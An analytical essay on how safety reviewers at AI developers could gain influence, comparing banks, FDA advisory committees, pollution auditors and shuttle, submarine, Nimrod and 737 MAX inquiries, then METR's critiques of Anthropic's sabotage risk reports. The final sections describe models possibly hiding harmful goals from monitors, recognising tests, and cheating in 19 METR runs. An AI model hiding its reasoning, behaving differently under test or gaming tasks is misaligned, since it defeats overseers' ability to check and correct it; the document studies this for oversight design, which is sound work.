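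A risk officer may make colleagues less careful. Many banks appointed chief risk officers around 2000, and their holdings of complex new derivatives then rose sharply. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) argues that the officers encouraged this because they wanted the highest return for a given amount of risk. Pernell suggests in a University of Toronto article that the post also led other managers to think someone else was dealing with risk. Engineers at Merrow might likewise test a model less thoroughly because they expect the safety team to catch any problem.

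### Advice at the Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs. It sometimes asks a committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public and vote. The agency's leaders make the final decision, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, so researchers can compare the committee's advice with what the agency did.

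Audrey Zhang and her colleagues compared 376 votes by FDA advisory committees from 2008 to 2015 with the agency's decisions. The agency followed the committees' recommendations 78 per cent of the time, according to BioWorld's *FDA to advisory committees*. In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) examined 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021 and found that 88 per cent of the agency's actions matched the votes.

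The two studies differ on whether the FDA is more cautious than its advisers. In Zhang's data, the agency was stricter than the committee after 23 per cent of favourable recommendations and more lenient after 19 per cent of unfavourable ones, according to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019). Daval and colleagues found that it followed favourable votes more closely than unfavourable ones, so on balance it approved more drugs than the committees recommended. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a research review, adds that when the agency approved a drug after an unfavourable vote, it usually did so without calling the committee back. Part of the difference between the studies may come from timing, because a company whose drug the FDA rejects can collect more data and apply again,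 so some rejections become approvals if researchers wait long enough.

Neither 78 nor 88 per cent measures how much influence the committees had, because two people who look at the same evidence will often agree anyway. Take the earlier example of 100 releases, 10 of them unsafe, in which the executive and the safety team each catch 70 per cent of unsafe models and wrongly block 10 per cent of safe ones, independently of each other. If the executive never reads the team's advice, the number of releases on which they agree is still

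10 × (0.7² + 0.3²) + 90 × (0.9² + 0.1²) = 79.6

An adviser with no influence could therefore match the rate in Zhang's study. Another company's safety team might lose the argument in 20 cases out of 100 but change the executive's mind in 10 others. Its agreement rate would also be 80 per cent, despite its considerable influence.

The FDA also chooses when to ask for advice. In *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*, Craven (2022) reports that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to an advisory committee fell from 59 per cent in 2011 to 6 per cent in 2021. An agency that consulted its advisers only on easy cases could have a high agreement rate and still decide everything else without them. Agency judges' win rates are misleading for the same reason.

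A vote also leaves out much of the advice. In 2019 an FDA advisory committee on cancer drugs voted 8 to 5 to delay approval of Xpovio, a drug for a blood cancer, but the agency approved it under its accelerated approval procedure. The agency may still have learned a good deal from the committee's discussion. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* examines meetings at which members said they had struggled to choose between yes and no. An AI developer that recorded only "recommend" or "do not recommend" would lose the same kind of information.

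A developer could better measure its safety team's influence by having executives write down a provisional decision before reading the team's advice, then counting how often they changed it. This count would miss improvements the product team made to a model because it expected criticism. Executives might also record whatever provisional decision made them look open-minded.

### Consumer advocates in electricity cases

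Electricity regulation is closer to adversarial advocacy. In many American states, a commission decides how much a private electricity company may charge. The company argues to the commissioners for higher prices, and a public consumer advocate may argue against them. Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006), in *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions*, counted 31 states that created such advocates in the 25 years after 1970.

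These advocates usually don't depend on the electricity company for their jobs. The City Energy Project's *Consumer Advocates Mini Guide* (2022) explains that many get their funding from the state budget or a fee on customers' bills. A governor, legislature or attorney general may appoint the head of their office.

Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, compared reviews of electricity prices between 1980 and 2007 in states with and without consumer advocates. After adjusting for other differences between the states, they found that commissions in states with advocates allowed companies a return on shareholders' money that was 0.45 percentage points lower. They calculate that this reduced the average company's operating income by $7.9 million, or 3.7 per cent. Households in these states also paid less relative to other customers.

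The main reason to doubt this result is that states did not create advocates at random. Holburn and Vanden Bergh found that Democratic governments were more likely to create one when they were unsure of winning the next election, apparently to protect consumers from their successors. Such a government might also have appointed commissioners who favoured consumers, and the effect of those appointments could then be mistaken for the effect of the advocate. Adjusting for permanent differences between states does not solve this problem if a state's politics changed around the time it created an advocate.

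Companies also requested fewer price reviews in states with advocates, which Fremeth and colleagues interpret as deliberate delay. If companies with weak cases waited, the remaining cases were stronger, so the estimate may be too low. Product teams at an AI developer might react similarly by presenting a new model as a minor update that does not need a hearing.

If the estimate is right, an opponent without a veto can change decisions that cost companies millions of dollars. The study did not measure which returns were correct, so it doesn't show that the decisions became more accurate. Lower returns help households in the short run, but returns that are too low may discourage companies from building power stations. A safety advocate might likewise win more delays without getting better at identifying which models need to be delayed.

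### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on capture comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. An auditor who reported a violation could lose a client, so he had much the same reason to hide bad news as the supervisor in Tirole's model of collusion. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial in which the researchers changed the system for some plants and left others under the old rules.

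Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figure was typically higher. The researchers made four changes. They assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could not choose lenient ones. A central fund paid the auditors, so plants could not threaten to withhold the fee. Other people re-checked some of the measurements, and auditors received more money for accurate reports.

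Auditors in the new system reported more truthfully and wrongly passed far fewer plants that broke the limits. The plants then reduced their pollution. The auditors still could not close a plant, but truthful reports presumably made the owners fear that the regulator would act.

The trial's randomized design rules out most other explanations. Its main weakness is that it tested the four changes together, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. For example, assigning auditors at random might have achieved little if they had no reason to fear a re-check. The results may also depend on a regulator that could punish violations, and on pollution being easy to measure twice.

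An AI developer could copy part of each change, but the full version would need an outside body.

| Change in Gujarat | What a developer could do itself | What an outside body would need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Draw lots to decide which safety staff review each model | Choose the evaluators, so that the developer cannot |
| Central payment | Let a board committee set the safety team's pay and budget | Collect fees from developers and pay evaluators from a common fund |
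| Re-checks | Have a second team repeat some of the tests | Repeat tests with its own access to the model and logs |
| Pay for accuracy | Reward results that others can reproduce, whether alarming or reassuring | Judge accuracy and pay the reward |

The internal versions protect the safety team from the product team, but not from the company as a whole. In Gujarat, the organisation under review was the plant. At an AI developer, it is the company, which includes both the board and the safety team, and both may gain from a successful launch. A second internal team may therefore overlook the same problem as the first, so re-checks probably benefit the most from using outsiders.

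The other changes have practical limits too. A company with only two biologists gains little by drawing lots between them. Paying for accuracy, like paying a supervisor for proof, works best when someone else can check the results.

### Offices with influence but no authority

Some reviewers have no veto, formal hearing or separate employer. Schlanger (2014), in *Offices of Goodness*, studies offices that Congress or a president puts inside an agency to promote a value that is not central to its work. For example, the staff of a civil liberties office in a security agency advise the people who run operations but cannot give them orders.

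Such an office depends on other tools. If it sees draft policies early, it can object before the agency has spent much money on them. Investigating complaints gives it facts that managers might not volunteer. It can report to Congress when managers ignore its advice, and it can train staff to recognise problems and ask for help. Merrow could give its safety team similar tools by sending it plans months before a launch, letting any employee report a concern to it, and forwarding its unresolved objections to the board.

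Schlanger argues that an agency must prepare these tools carefully and deliberately build and maintain both the office's influence and its commitment to its purpose. These goals can conflict. Staff gain influence by helping colleagues get projects approved, but they may gradually adopt their colleagues' outlook. If they object to everything, they keep their commitment, but colleagues may stop inviting them to meetings.

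Her article uses a different kind of evidence from the bank and auditor studies. *Notice & Comment*, a blog on administrative law, lists it among works that draw on their authors' experience inside government. That experience helps explain how an office gains influence, but without a comparison group, readers cannot tell from it how much any one tool changes an agency's decisions.

### Power, independence and information

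None of these studies varied a reviewer's power, independence or information while holding the other two constant, but differences between the studies suggest what each factor contributes.

The power to make final refusals helped the mortgage risk managers, but reviewers can be effective without it. Gujarat's auditors and the electricity advocates seem to have changed companies' behaviour or income because they reported to or argued before someone who could act. The Dodd-Frank results suggest that a senior title alone achieves little. An AI developer could therefore benefit from a safety team that has no veto, as long as whoever decides on releases is willing to block one.

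Independence has the best experimental support, since auditors doing the same job became more honest once plants no longer chose or paid them. The mortgage risk managers worked for the bank, but their pay did not rise with the number of loans. This suggests that internal reviewers can be independent enough to catch mistakes that cost their employer money. But the bank kept its mortgages, so it bore the losses when borrowers defaulted. An AI developer may bear only a small part of the harm from a dangerous release, so a safety team on fixed salaries could still face pressure from the whole company to approve it.

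The mortgage risk managers did well without meeting borrowers because they had documents such as income statements and property appraisals, and Gujarat's auditors took their own measurements. A safety team that has to ask the product team which tests it ran is in a weaker position than either, and none of these studies measured how well a veto works in that position.

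## What accident investigations found about safety offices

Banks and pollution regulators handle thousands of ordinary cases, so researchers can count their reviewers' mistakes. AI developers' safety teams also have to prevent rare catastrophes, and the most detailed accounts of reviewers with that job come from official accident inquiries. Investigators can question witnesses and read internal messages, so they often learn who objected, who heard the objection and why the work went ahead.

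### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned that cold would make the rings too stiff to seal quickly. The forecast for launch was 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest previous flight, the rings had been at 53°F (12°C).

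The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the telephone conference that followed. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was "appalled", but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private, but the discussion lasted thirty. Two engineers argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior executive then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided that Thiokol would recommend launching.

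Hardy had promised not to overrule Thiokol, so the company had something close to a veto that night. The Commission found that it gave way "to accommodate a major customer".

Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening he was instead trying to prove that the booster would fail, and he could not. Roger Boisjoly, one of the two engineers, had no figures to support his worry. Under the usual rule, the same lack of data would have delayed the launch. The burden of proof shifted during a phone call, and Lund realised this only days later, whereas formal models treat it as something the decider chooses.

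NASA's own safety staff took no part in the call, because nobody thought to invite them. The Rogers Commission describes Marshall's safety and quality office as a "watch dog" over the engineers' judgement. But the head of that office reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. A safety officer on the call would have had to contradict Hardy, who was that director's deputy. At headquarters, the chief engineer was responsible for safety across NASA and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. The safety staff had also helped to weaken the system. In 1983 the safety director at another NASA centre proposed a change, meant to cut paperwork, that ended Marshall's duty to report most safety problems to the shuttle's programme manager.

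The office's most useful contribution would have been analysis. Only one of the booster joints in question had a problem in the first nine flights, but more than half of the later flights had problems, and no one in the safety office had studied the trend. On the call, the engineers stressed a damaged joint from the 53°F flight, and somebody replied that a flight at 75°F had damage too. The Commission later looked at all the flights, including those without damage. The rings had heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about one time in 300. Without this analysis, a safety office with a veto would have had little more evidence than Boisjoly did.

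The Rogers Commission recommended a new safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator and have "direct authority" over safety throughout the agency. It also recommended a safety panel that would report to the shuttle's programme manager. NASA instead put the panel under the new safety office, and NASA officials told GAO, Congress's audit office, that this made the panel more independent.

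### Columbia

NASA created the new safety office in July 1986, but its head never received direct authority over safety work at the agency's centres, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Safety staff at the centres still got most of their funding from the programmes they checked. GAO criticised this arrangement in 1990, but NASA did not change it. The shuttle programme "bought" safety services from the centres, so its managers could decide how much checking to pay for.

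On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing 82 seconds after launch. While Columbia was in orbit, a team of engineers asked for pictures of the damage. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had "inverted" the burden of proof, as it had before Challenger.

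This time safety staff were present, both on the engineers' team and among the managers, but said very little. They had considerable formal standing, since the headquarters safety office signed the certificate of readiness before each flight. But one official at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters at once, and ran a pre-launch safety review in which he assessed his own work. The Board thought that safety staff could either rubber-stamp the programme's analysis or try to win an argument in a meeting where the other side "almost always has more information and analytic capability". Aghion and Tirole would call this formal authority without real authority.

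A task force had suggested a stronger veto the year before, under which an independent safety body, NASA and its main contractor would each hold one of "three keys" to each launch. The Board agreed that an independent body should be able to stop preparations for a flight, but did not think the third key was a perfect solution. It recommended an independent technical authority, which would set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body that could waive them. The authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Board, in Warwick's report for FlightGlobal.

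The number of waivers shows why the Board cared about who granted them. NASA listed 4,222 critical items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

A safety office whose only power is a final veto has to use it when the launch date is close and the pressure is greatest. A technical authority can act much earlier. In October 2002, for example, a shuttle lost a large piece of foam, and managers declined to class this as an in-flight anomaly. Under the Board's proposal, a technical authority would have made that decision instead. At Merrow, the invented AI developer, a technical authority would decide whether four runs with a missing log counted as an anomaly. If company rules required complete logs, the product team would need a waiver before launch.

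NASA set up a technical authority, at first under its chief engineer, and later ran it through the engineering departments of its centres. Before the shuttle Discovery's flight in July 2006, both the chief engineer and the head of safety recorded a "no-go" because foam could still break off certain parts of the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overrode them, and Discovery flew and returned safely. The two officials had not appealed, because the crew could have waited at the space station for rescue if foam had damaged the shuttle.

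The two officials therefore had an advisory role in that decision, but a much better one than their predecessors had. Griffin, who made the decision, heard their objection and took responsibility for rejecting it. The safe landing does not prove that he was right.

### The Navy's submarines

The Columbia investigators compared NASA unfavourably with SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. The Navy created it in June 1963, two months after the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that a shipyard had tested 145 of Thresher's roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints, on condition that the tests did not delay the vessel. Fourteen per cent of those tested were substandard. The Navy believes at least one joint failed at depth and flooded the engine room.

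SUBSAFE is meant only to keep water out of a submarine and to get the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. It divides power among three parts of the U.S. Navy's engineering command, an arrangement the Navy calls "separation of powers" in its slides.

| Part | Main job | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | Manages cost, schedule and performance, and collects the evidence that the submarine meets the requirements | Can hold back a submarine by not presenting it for certification |
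| Technical authority | Sets the technical requirements and decides on waivers | Can refuse a waiver, or refuse to approve the evidence |
| Safety and quality office | Audits shipyards, contractors and the command's own headquarters | Can refuse to approve the evidence |

A senior official then confirms that everyone agrees, discusses any dissent, and decides whether to certify the submarine for sea trials. A second review follows the trials. The process therefore gives the technical authority and the safety office each something like a veto, and it also has a decider who hears objections. The official who certifies submarines after major maintenance heads the directorate that contains the safety office, and so is not a complete outsider.

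The people who want the submarine to sail bear the burden of proof. Sullivan explained that nothing can be certified without documented evidence, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". If Thiokol had been working under that rule, Lund would not have needed to prove that the O-rings would fail.

The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years. From then until Sullivan's testimony in 2003 it lost one, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard. SUBSAFE had not certified the Scorpion, so the Navy had never lost a certified submarine, but Sullivan thought the programme would not have saved the Scorpion.

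That comparison makes SUBSAFE look somewhat better than it should, because many of the earlier losses involved primitive boats or happened during the Second World War. Between 1946 and the end of 1963, the Navy lost three submarines, or one every six years. At that rate it would have lost six or seven in the next forty years, and the chance of losing no more than one would have been about 1 per cent. Leaving out the Thresher, whose loss prompted the programme, raises that chance to roughly 6 per cent. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the drop in losses, but the Navy also changed submarine design, materials, maintenance and training, and any of these changes could have prevented accidents.

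The three-way split is even harder to credit because the Navy did not make the safety and quality office an independent organisation within its directorate until 1985, when SUBSAFE had already gone 22 years without losing a certified submarine. The office's findings are better evidence of its value. Its audits and a review by senior experts showed that past success had made people complacent, and that they had begun to treat firm requirements as goals. Faults in SUBSAFE components had helped to prompt the review, and the loss of Challenger added urgency, but the Navy found these problems without losing a certified submarine.

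The Navy's nuclear reactor programme has a similar record with a different structure. It had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident when the Columbia Accident Investigation Board studied it. According to a NASA benchmarking report (2003), the programme builds safety so thoroughly into everyone's work that a separate safety office is "unnecessary". The technical managers responsible for each affected system must agree to critical decisions, so they can block them, but they are the engineers who run the work rather than a separate team of reviewers.

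Both programmes also benefit from the Navy's decades of building similar vessels, an advantage that AI developers lack. NASA (2002) noted that submarine designers rely more on earlier designs than spacecraft designers do. The Navy can therefore write down what a good weld looks like and audit every shipyard against that standard. Nobody can yet write an equally precise standard for a model that will not deceive its users, so an AI technical authority would have to rely more on judgement and less on compliance.

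### Nimrod

The documents SUBSAFE insists on are useful only if people read them critically. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably leaked into a compartment containing a very hot pipe. The Ministry of Defence had accepted a safety case for the aircraft the year before.

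*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service must be safe, and had treated the document as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis and presented it as finished with more than 40 per cent of the hazards still "open" and more than 30 per cent "unclassified". The safety case covered the compartment where the fire probably began, but rated the risk there as tolerable.

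The ministry's project team and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, should both have caught this. The project team was responsible for the aircraft's safety, but it gave much of the job to a fairly junior member of staff and did not supervise him properly. QinetiQ was the independent adviser, so its support gave the safety case credibility. Haddon-Cave found that it had backed BAE's work without properly checking it, and called its approach "lax and compliant". QinetiQ was independent of the manufacturer, but it worked for the project team, which wanted the safety case finished.

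Haddon-Cave recommended an independent airworthiness regulator, and the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. He also wanted to shorten safety cases and rename them "risk cases", so that their writers would think about danger instead of trying to prove that the aircraft was safe. Clymer and colleagues want to keep the safety case and have different people write a second document. Their proposal deals more directly with what went wrong, because a writer who believes the aircraft is safe may go on believing it after the document is renamed.

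An opponent could have cited the hot-air duct that burst in another Nimrod in 2004 and the fleet's long history of fuel leaks. But QinetiQ also had a duty to be critical, and did not carry it out. A company that asks for a risk case would have to check that the people who wrote it had read the files.

### Boeing 737 MAX

Some reviewers have a regulator's legal power but work for the company they review. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected employees of aircraft manufacturers check on its behalf whether designs meet its rules. These employees can refuse to approve a design, so in principle they have a veto backed by the government, but the manufacturer still pays them.

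Boeing employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX, which crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and in Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. A 2020 investigation by the US House transportation committee found that in 2015 one of the employees who represented the FAA asked whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the test, but the company did not tell the agency.

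The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees. Of those who replied, 39 per cent had perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it, even though their veto was backed by law. The survey cannot show whether pressure changed any decision about the 737 MAX.

Moving the decision outside the company might not have been enough either. The committee described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts.

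Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires the FAA to approve the employees manufacturers choose for this work, and that penalises supervisors who interfere with them. Boeing also changed the employees' reporting lines. In 2024 an expert panel set up under the law found this an improvement, but thought managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs. A safety team with a veto over releases would need protection against the same kinds of retaliation. At Merrow, that would mean that the chief executive no longer decided the safety team's pay or layoffs, and that its members could speak to the board or a regulator without permission.

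### Cases that never reach an inquiry

Accident inquiries begin with a disaster, so they cannot show how often objections are right. Suppose 2 of 100 launches end in disaster, and engineers objected before both. If they also objected before 2 safe launches, half of their objections preceded a disaster, but if they objected before 30 safe launches, only one in sixteen did. Investigators who looked only at the two disasters would find the same ignored warnings in both cases, and might recommend a veto. In the second case, the veto would also stop 30 flights that would have landed safely, although some of those might have been too risky to fly.

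The shuttle's history includes both kinds of case missing from accident investigations, hazards that did not cause an accident and delays that may have been unnecessary. The foam that destroyed Columbia came from a part of the tank that had shed foam on about one in ten of the flights with pictures, and the earlier shuttles had all returned. A safety officer who had tried to ground the fleet each time would have looked wrong for twenty years. NASA also sometimes kept shuttles on the ground on its own initiative, in some cases for months, because of wiring faults and cracked parts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board mentions these delays but had no reason to investigate whether they were necessary.

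Knowing the outcome also makes warnings look clearer than they were. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, the Rogers Commission thought managers had failed to prevent a "predictable" accident. But Mulloy had arguments for his position that night, including tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F. The Columbia investigators were aware of hindsight bias and tried to describe each decision as it had looked to the people making it. They accepted that foam had seemed a minor nuisance and that its importance "became clear only in retrospect".

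The Board offered one comparison that includes successful launches as well as failures. Rockets that the Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded research centre, had independently checked for the US Air Force failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial rockets. However, the figures come from a briefing at a forum run by the Aerospace Corporation itself. The Air Force may also have had fewer failures because it used more proven rockets or spent more on each launch.

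Some of the investigators' findings depend much less on hindsight. Marshall's safety office reported to the engineers whose work it checked, and anyone could have seen this on the organisation chart before Challenger flew. The same is true of the shuttle programme's control over safety budgets, the open hazards in the Nimrod's safety case and the survey of Boeing's employees. An AI developer can look for similar weaknesses without waiting for an accident. To learn whether its safety team objects too often or too rarely, it would have to record every objection, including objections to releases that caused no harm, and ask people who do not know the outcome to judge whether each was reasonable.

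## What happened at AI developers when reviewers objected

Accident investigators study objections that came before a disaster. Most of the known objections at AI developers concern models that people went on to use without a disaster, so they supply some of the cases that accident reports leave out. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic has published critiques of its risk reports by people who had no say in its decisions. Outsiders have learned about disputes at OpenAI mostly from the press, company statements and former staff.

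### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic tried this kind of review in 2025 on its report about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. The company's Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR, a non-profit evaluator, each wrote a critique. Neither critique could affect the model's release, because Opus 4 was already on sale. Anthropic (2025) treated the report as practice because it had judged the model too weak to reach the threshold at which its policy would require one.

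Both groups of reviewers accepted that the risk was very low, although the stress-testing team disputed some of the framing. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) largely agreed with both critiques but did not endorse every concern. They thought more discussion could have settled some of the disagreements.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) contains three "significant" objections, meaning they raised real doubt about part of the argument without overturning its conclusion. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might pursue a harmful goal without writing anything about it, especially if training had discouraged it from writing about such goals. METR also thought Opus 4 might recognise tests without any visible reasoning, which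 would make good behaviour in those tests less reassuring. Finally, METR objected that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as tampering with the training data of later models.

The review's most useful result came from a routine checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm, similar to one it had used with OpenAI. One assumption was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning. Such penalties can teach a model to leave those thoughts out, which makes it harder to monitor. Anthropic first answered that the pressure on the model's reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that its answer might be wrong and revised parts of its report. It blamed "internal miscommunications" that became clear only because of METR's questions.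 Anthropic had moved away from this kind of training in newer models, and credited METR with speeding up some of the changes.

According to Bowman, the stress-testing team had the same information as the report's writers, but the error came out only when METR asked. This resembles the experiment in which an opponent was better than a neutral questioner at bringing out a damaging fact, but only if the opponent already had a clue, as METR did from its checklist.

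METR still depended on Anthropic for most of its facts. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, and Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal chat. By the time METR published its review, it had interviewed only one person, whose account broadly matched the company's. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor.

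An earlier draft of METR's review contained 6 significant and 17 minor objections, while the final version contained 3 and 9. Anthropic had answered many of them by editing its report, mostly to clarify the existing situation rather than to add safeguards. The shorter list therefore shows that the report had improved, but not that the model had become safer.

Writing the report revealed ways to make later models safer. Anthropic listed possible new protections, including automatic monitoring of most internal use. It estimated that a monitor able to interrupt the model could reduce the risks more than tenfold. Bowman described a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking, although it mattered for two or three of the nine routes to catastrophe in the report. A company that wrote its safety case before release could fix such problems in time.

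### Claude Opus 4.6

METR's next review, of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, was much faster. Anthropic shared a draft of the report on 11 February 2026. METR asked about more than two dozen points and sent back a draft review two weeks later, and Anthropic revised the report on 3 March. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions, so readers can see which objections Anthropic answered.

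The revision led METR to drop two significant and six minor objections. One significant objection was that Anthropic had considered how a model might acquire harmful goals through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, but had neglected other stages of training. The other was that Anthropic had not clearly described, ideally in testable form, the abilities a model would need to commit sabotage.

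METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) still marked as "uncertain" one of the report's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from Anthropic's tests. METR expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial. In its own tests of how long a task each model could complete, METR had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although it had not tested the two models in the same way.

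METR withdrew or downgraded several objections after private correspondence with Anthropic. It reports the outcome but usually not the evidence, so readers can't see some of its reasons for confidence. Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This slightly reassured METR about the model but made it a little more inclined to suspect undiscovered errors in the other experiments.

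METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

### A survey of sixteen people

Anthropic published its first full Risk Report under its new policy in February 2026. One section argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

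METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the most important survey question, which was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 staff had put the chance at 40 per cent, they would have chosen that answer, and the company could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

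Five people at first gave a higher answer. Three thought the model would probably reach the threshold, and two thought it already had. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the eleven who had given the reassuring answer, so only people who had overestimated the model had a chance to correct themselves. METR had seen only summaries of these conversations, but the summaries did not suggest strong pressure.

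Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had assumed this person was thinking of something else. In its original review, METR (2026) classed this miscount as a significant problem. METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording and published a second version of the review on that assumption.

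The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic told staff in the survey that it would use it to rule a dangerous capability in or out, and the key table was about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them, because of its earlier experiments on programmers. METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it, for example by running every experiment while humans chose the direction.

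METR judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, and would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion mainly because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research.

| Report that METR reviewed | METR's view of the conclusion | A main objection that remained | How METR's objections changed |
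|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on Opus 4 | Agreed | The model might pursue harmful goals without writing about them | From 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 and 9 |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | Agreed | The model might recognise tests and hide its behaviour | 2 significant and 6 minor ones dropped |
| February 2026 section on automated research | Agreed, on outside evidence | The survey could not show that the risk was very low | 1 significant and 1 minor one dropped, on the assumption that Anthropic would correct its text |

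The three agreements out of three support Anthropic's releases less strongly than they may seem to, because in both reviews of Opus 4.6, part of METR's confidence came from what happened after the release. Nobody could have known this when making the decision, and such evidence would come too late for the first model that really was dangerous.

METR's role as a balanced reviewer also affected the result. It looked for evidence on both sides and filled a gap in Anthropic's case with its own tests. An advocate with a duty to oppose release would have left that gap for Anthropic to fill. If whoever decided on release had put the burden of proof on the company, as the Navy does with its submarines, Anthropic would have had to run a better survey or find other evidence first. That would have made the safety case sounder but might have delayed a model that METR now considers safe in this respect.

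### Anthropic's veto over its reviewer

Anthropic's agreement with METR let it veto publication of the two 2026 reviews. For the pilot, METR had understood informally that Anthropic would check the text only for confidential information. Anthropic allowed METR to publish all three reviews. The only change was in the Opus 4.6 sabotage review, where METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

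The agreement also allowed METR to tell the public that it was working on each review, so people would have noticed if Anthropic had suppressed one. The same protection might help an internal safety team. A developer could announce that the team was writing a risk case, even if it kept the contents private.

A reviewer can still soften a review that has been announced. METR has no financial relationship with Anthropic, according to Bowman, so it is less exposed to pressure than the pollution auditors in Gujarat, whom the plants paid directly. But it needs Anthropic's permission to see confidential material, and might fear losing that access after a harsh review. METR wrote that the publication check had not changed its conclusions or tone in the pilot, and it wants future agreements to let the company redact only sensitive details. Its blunt verdict on the 16-person survey also suggests that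 it had not become timid.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The Next Web reported that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off.

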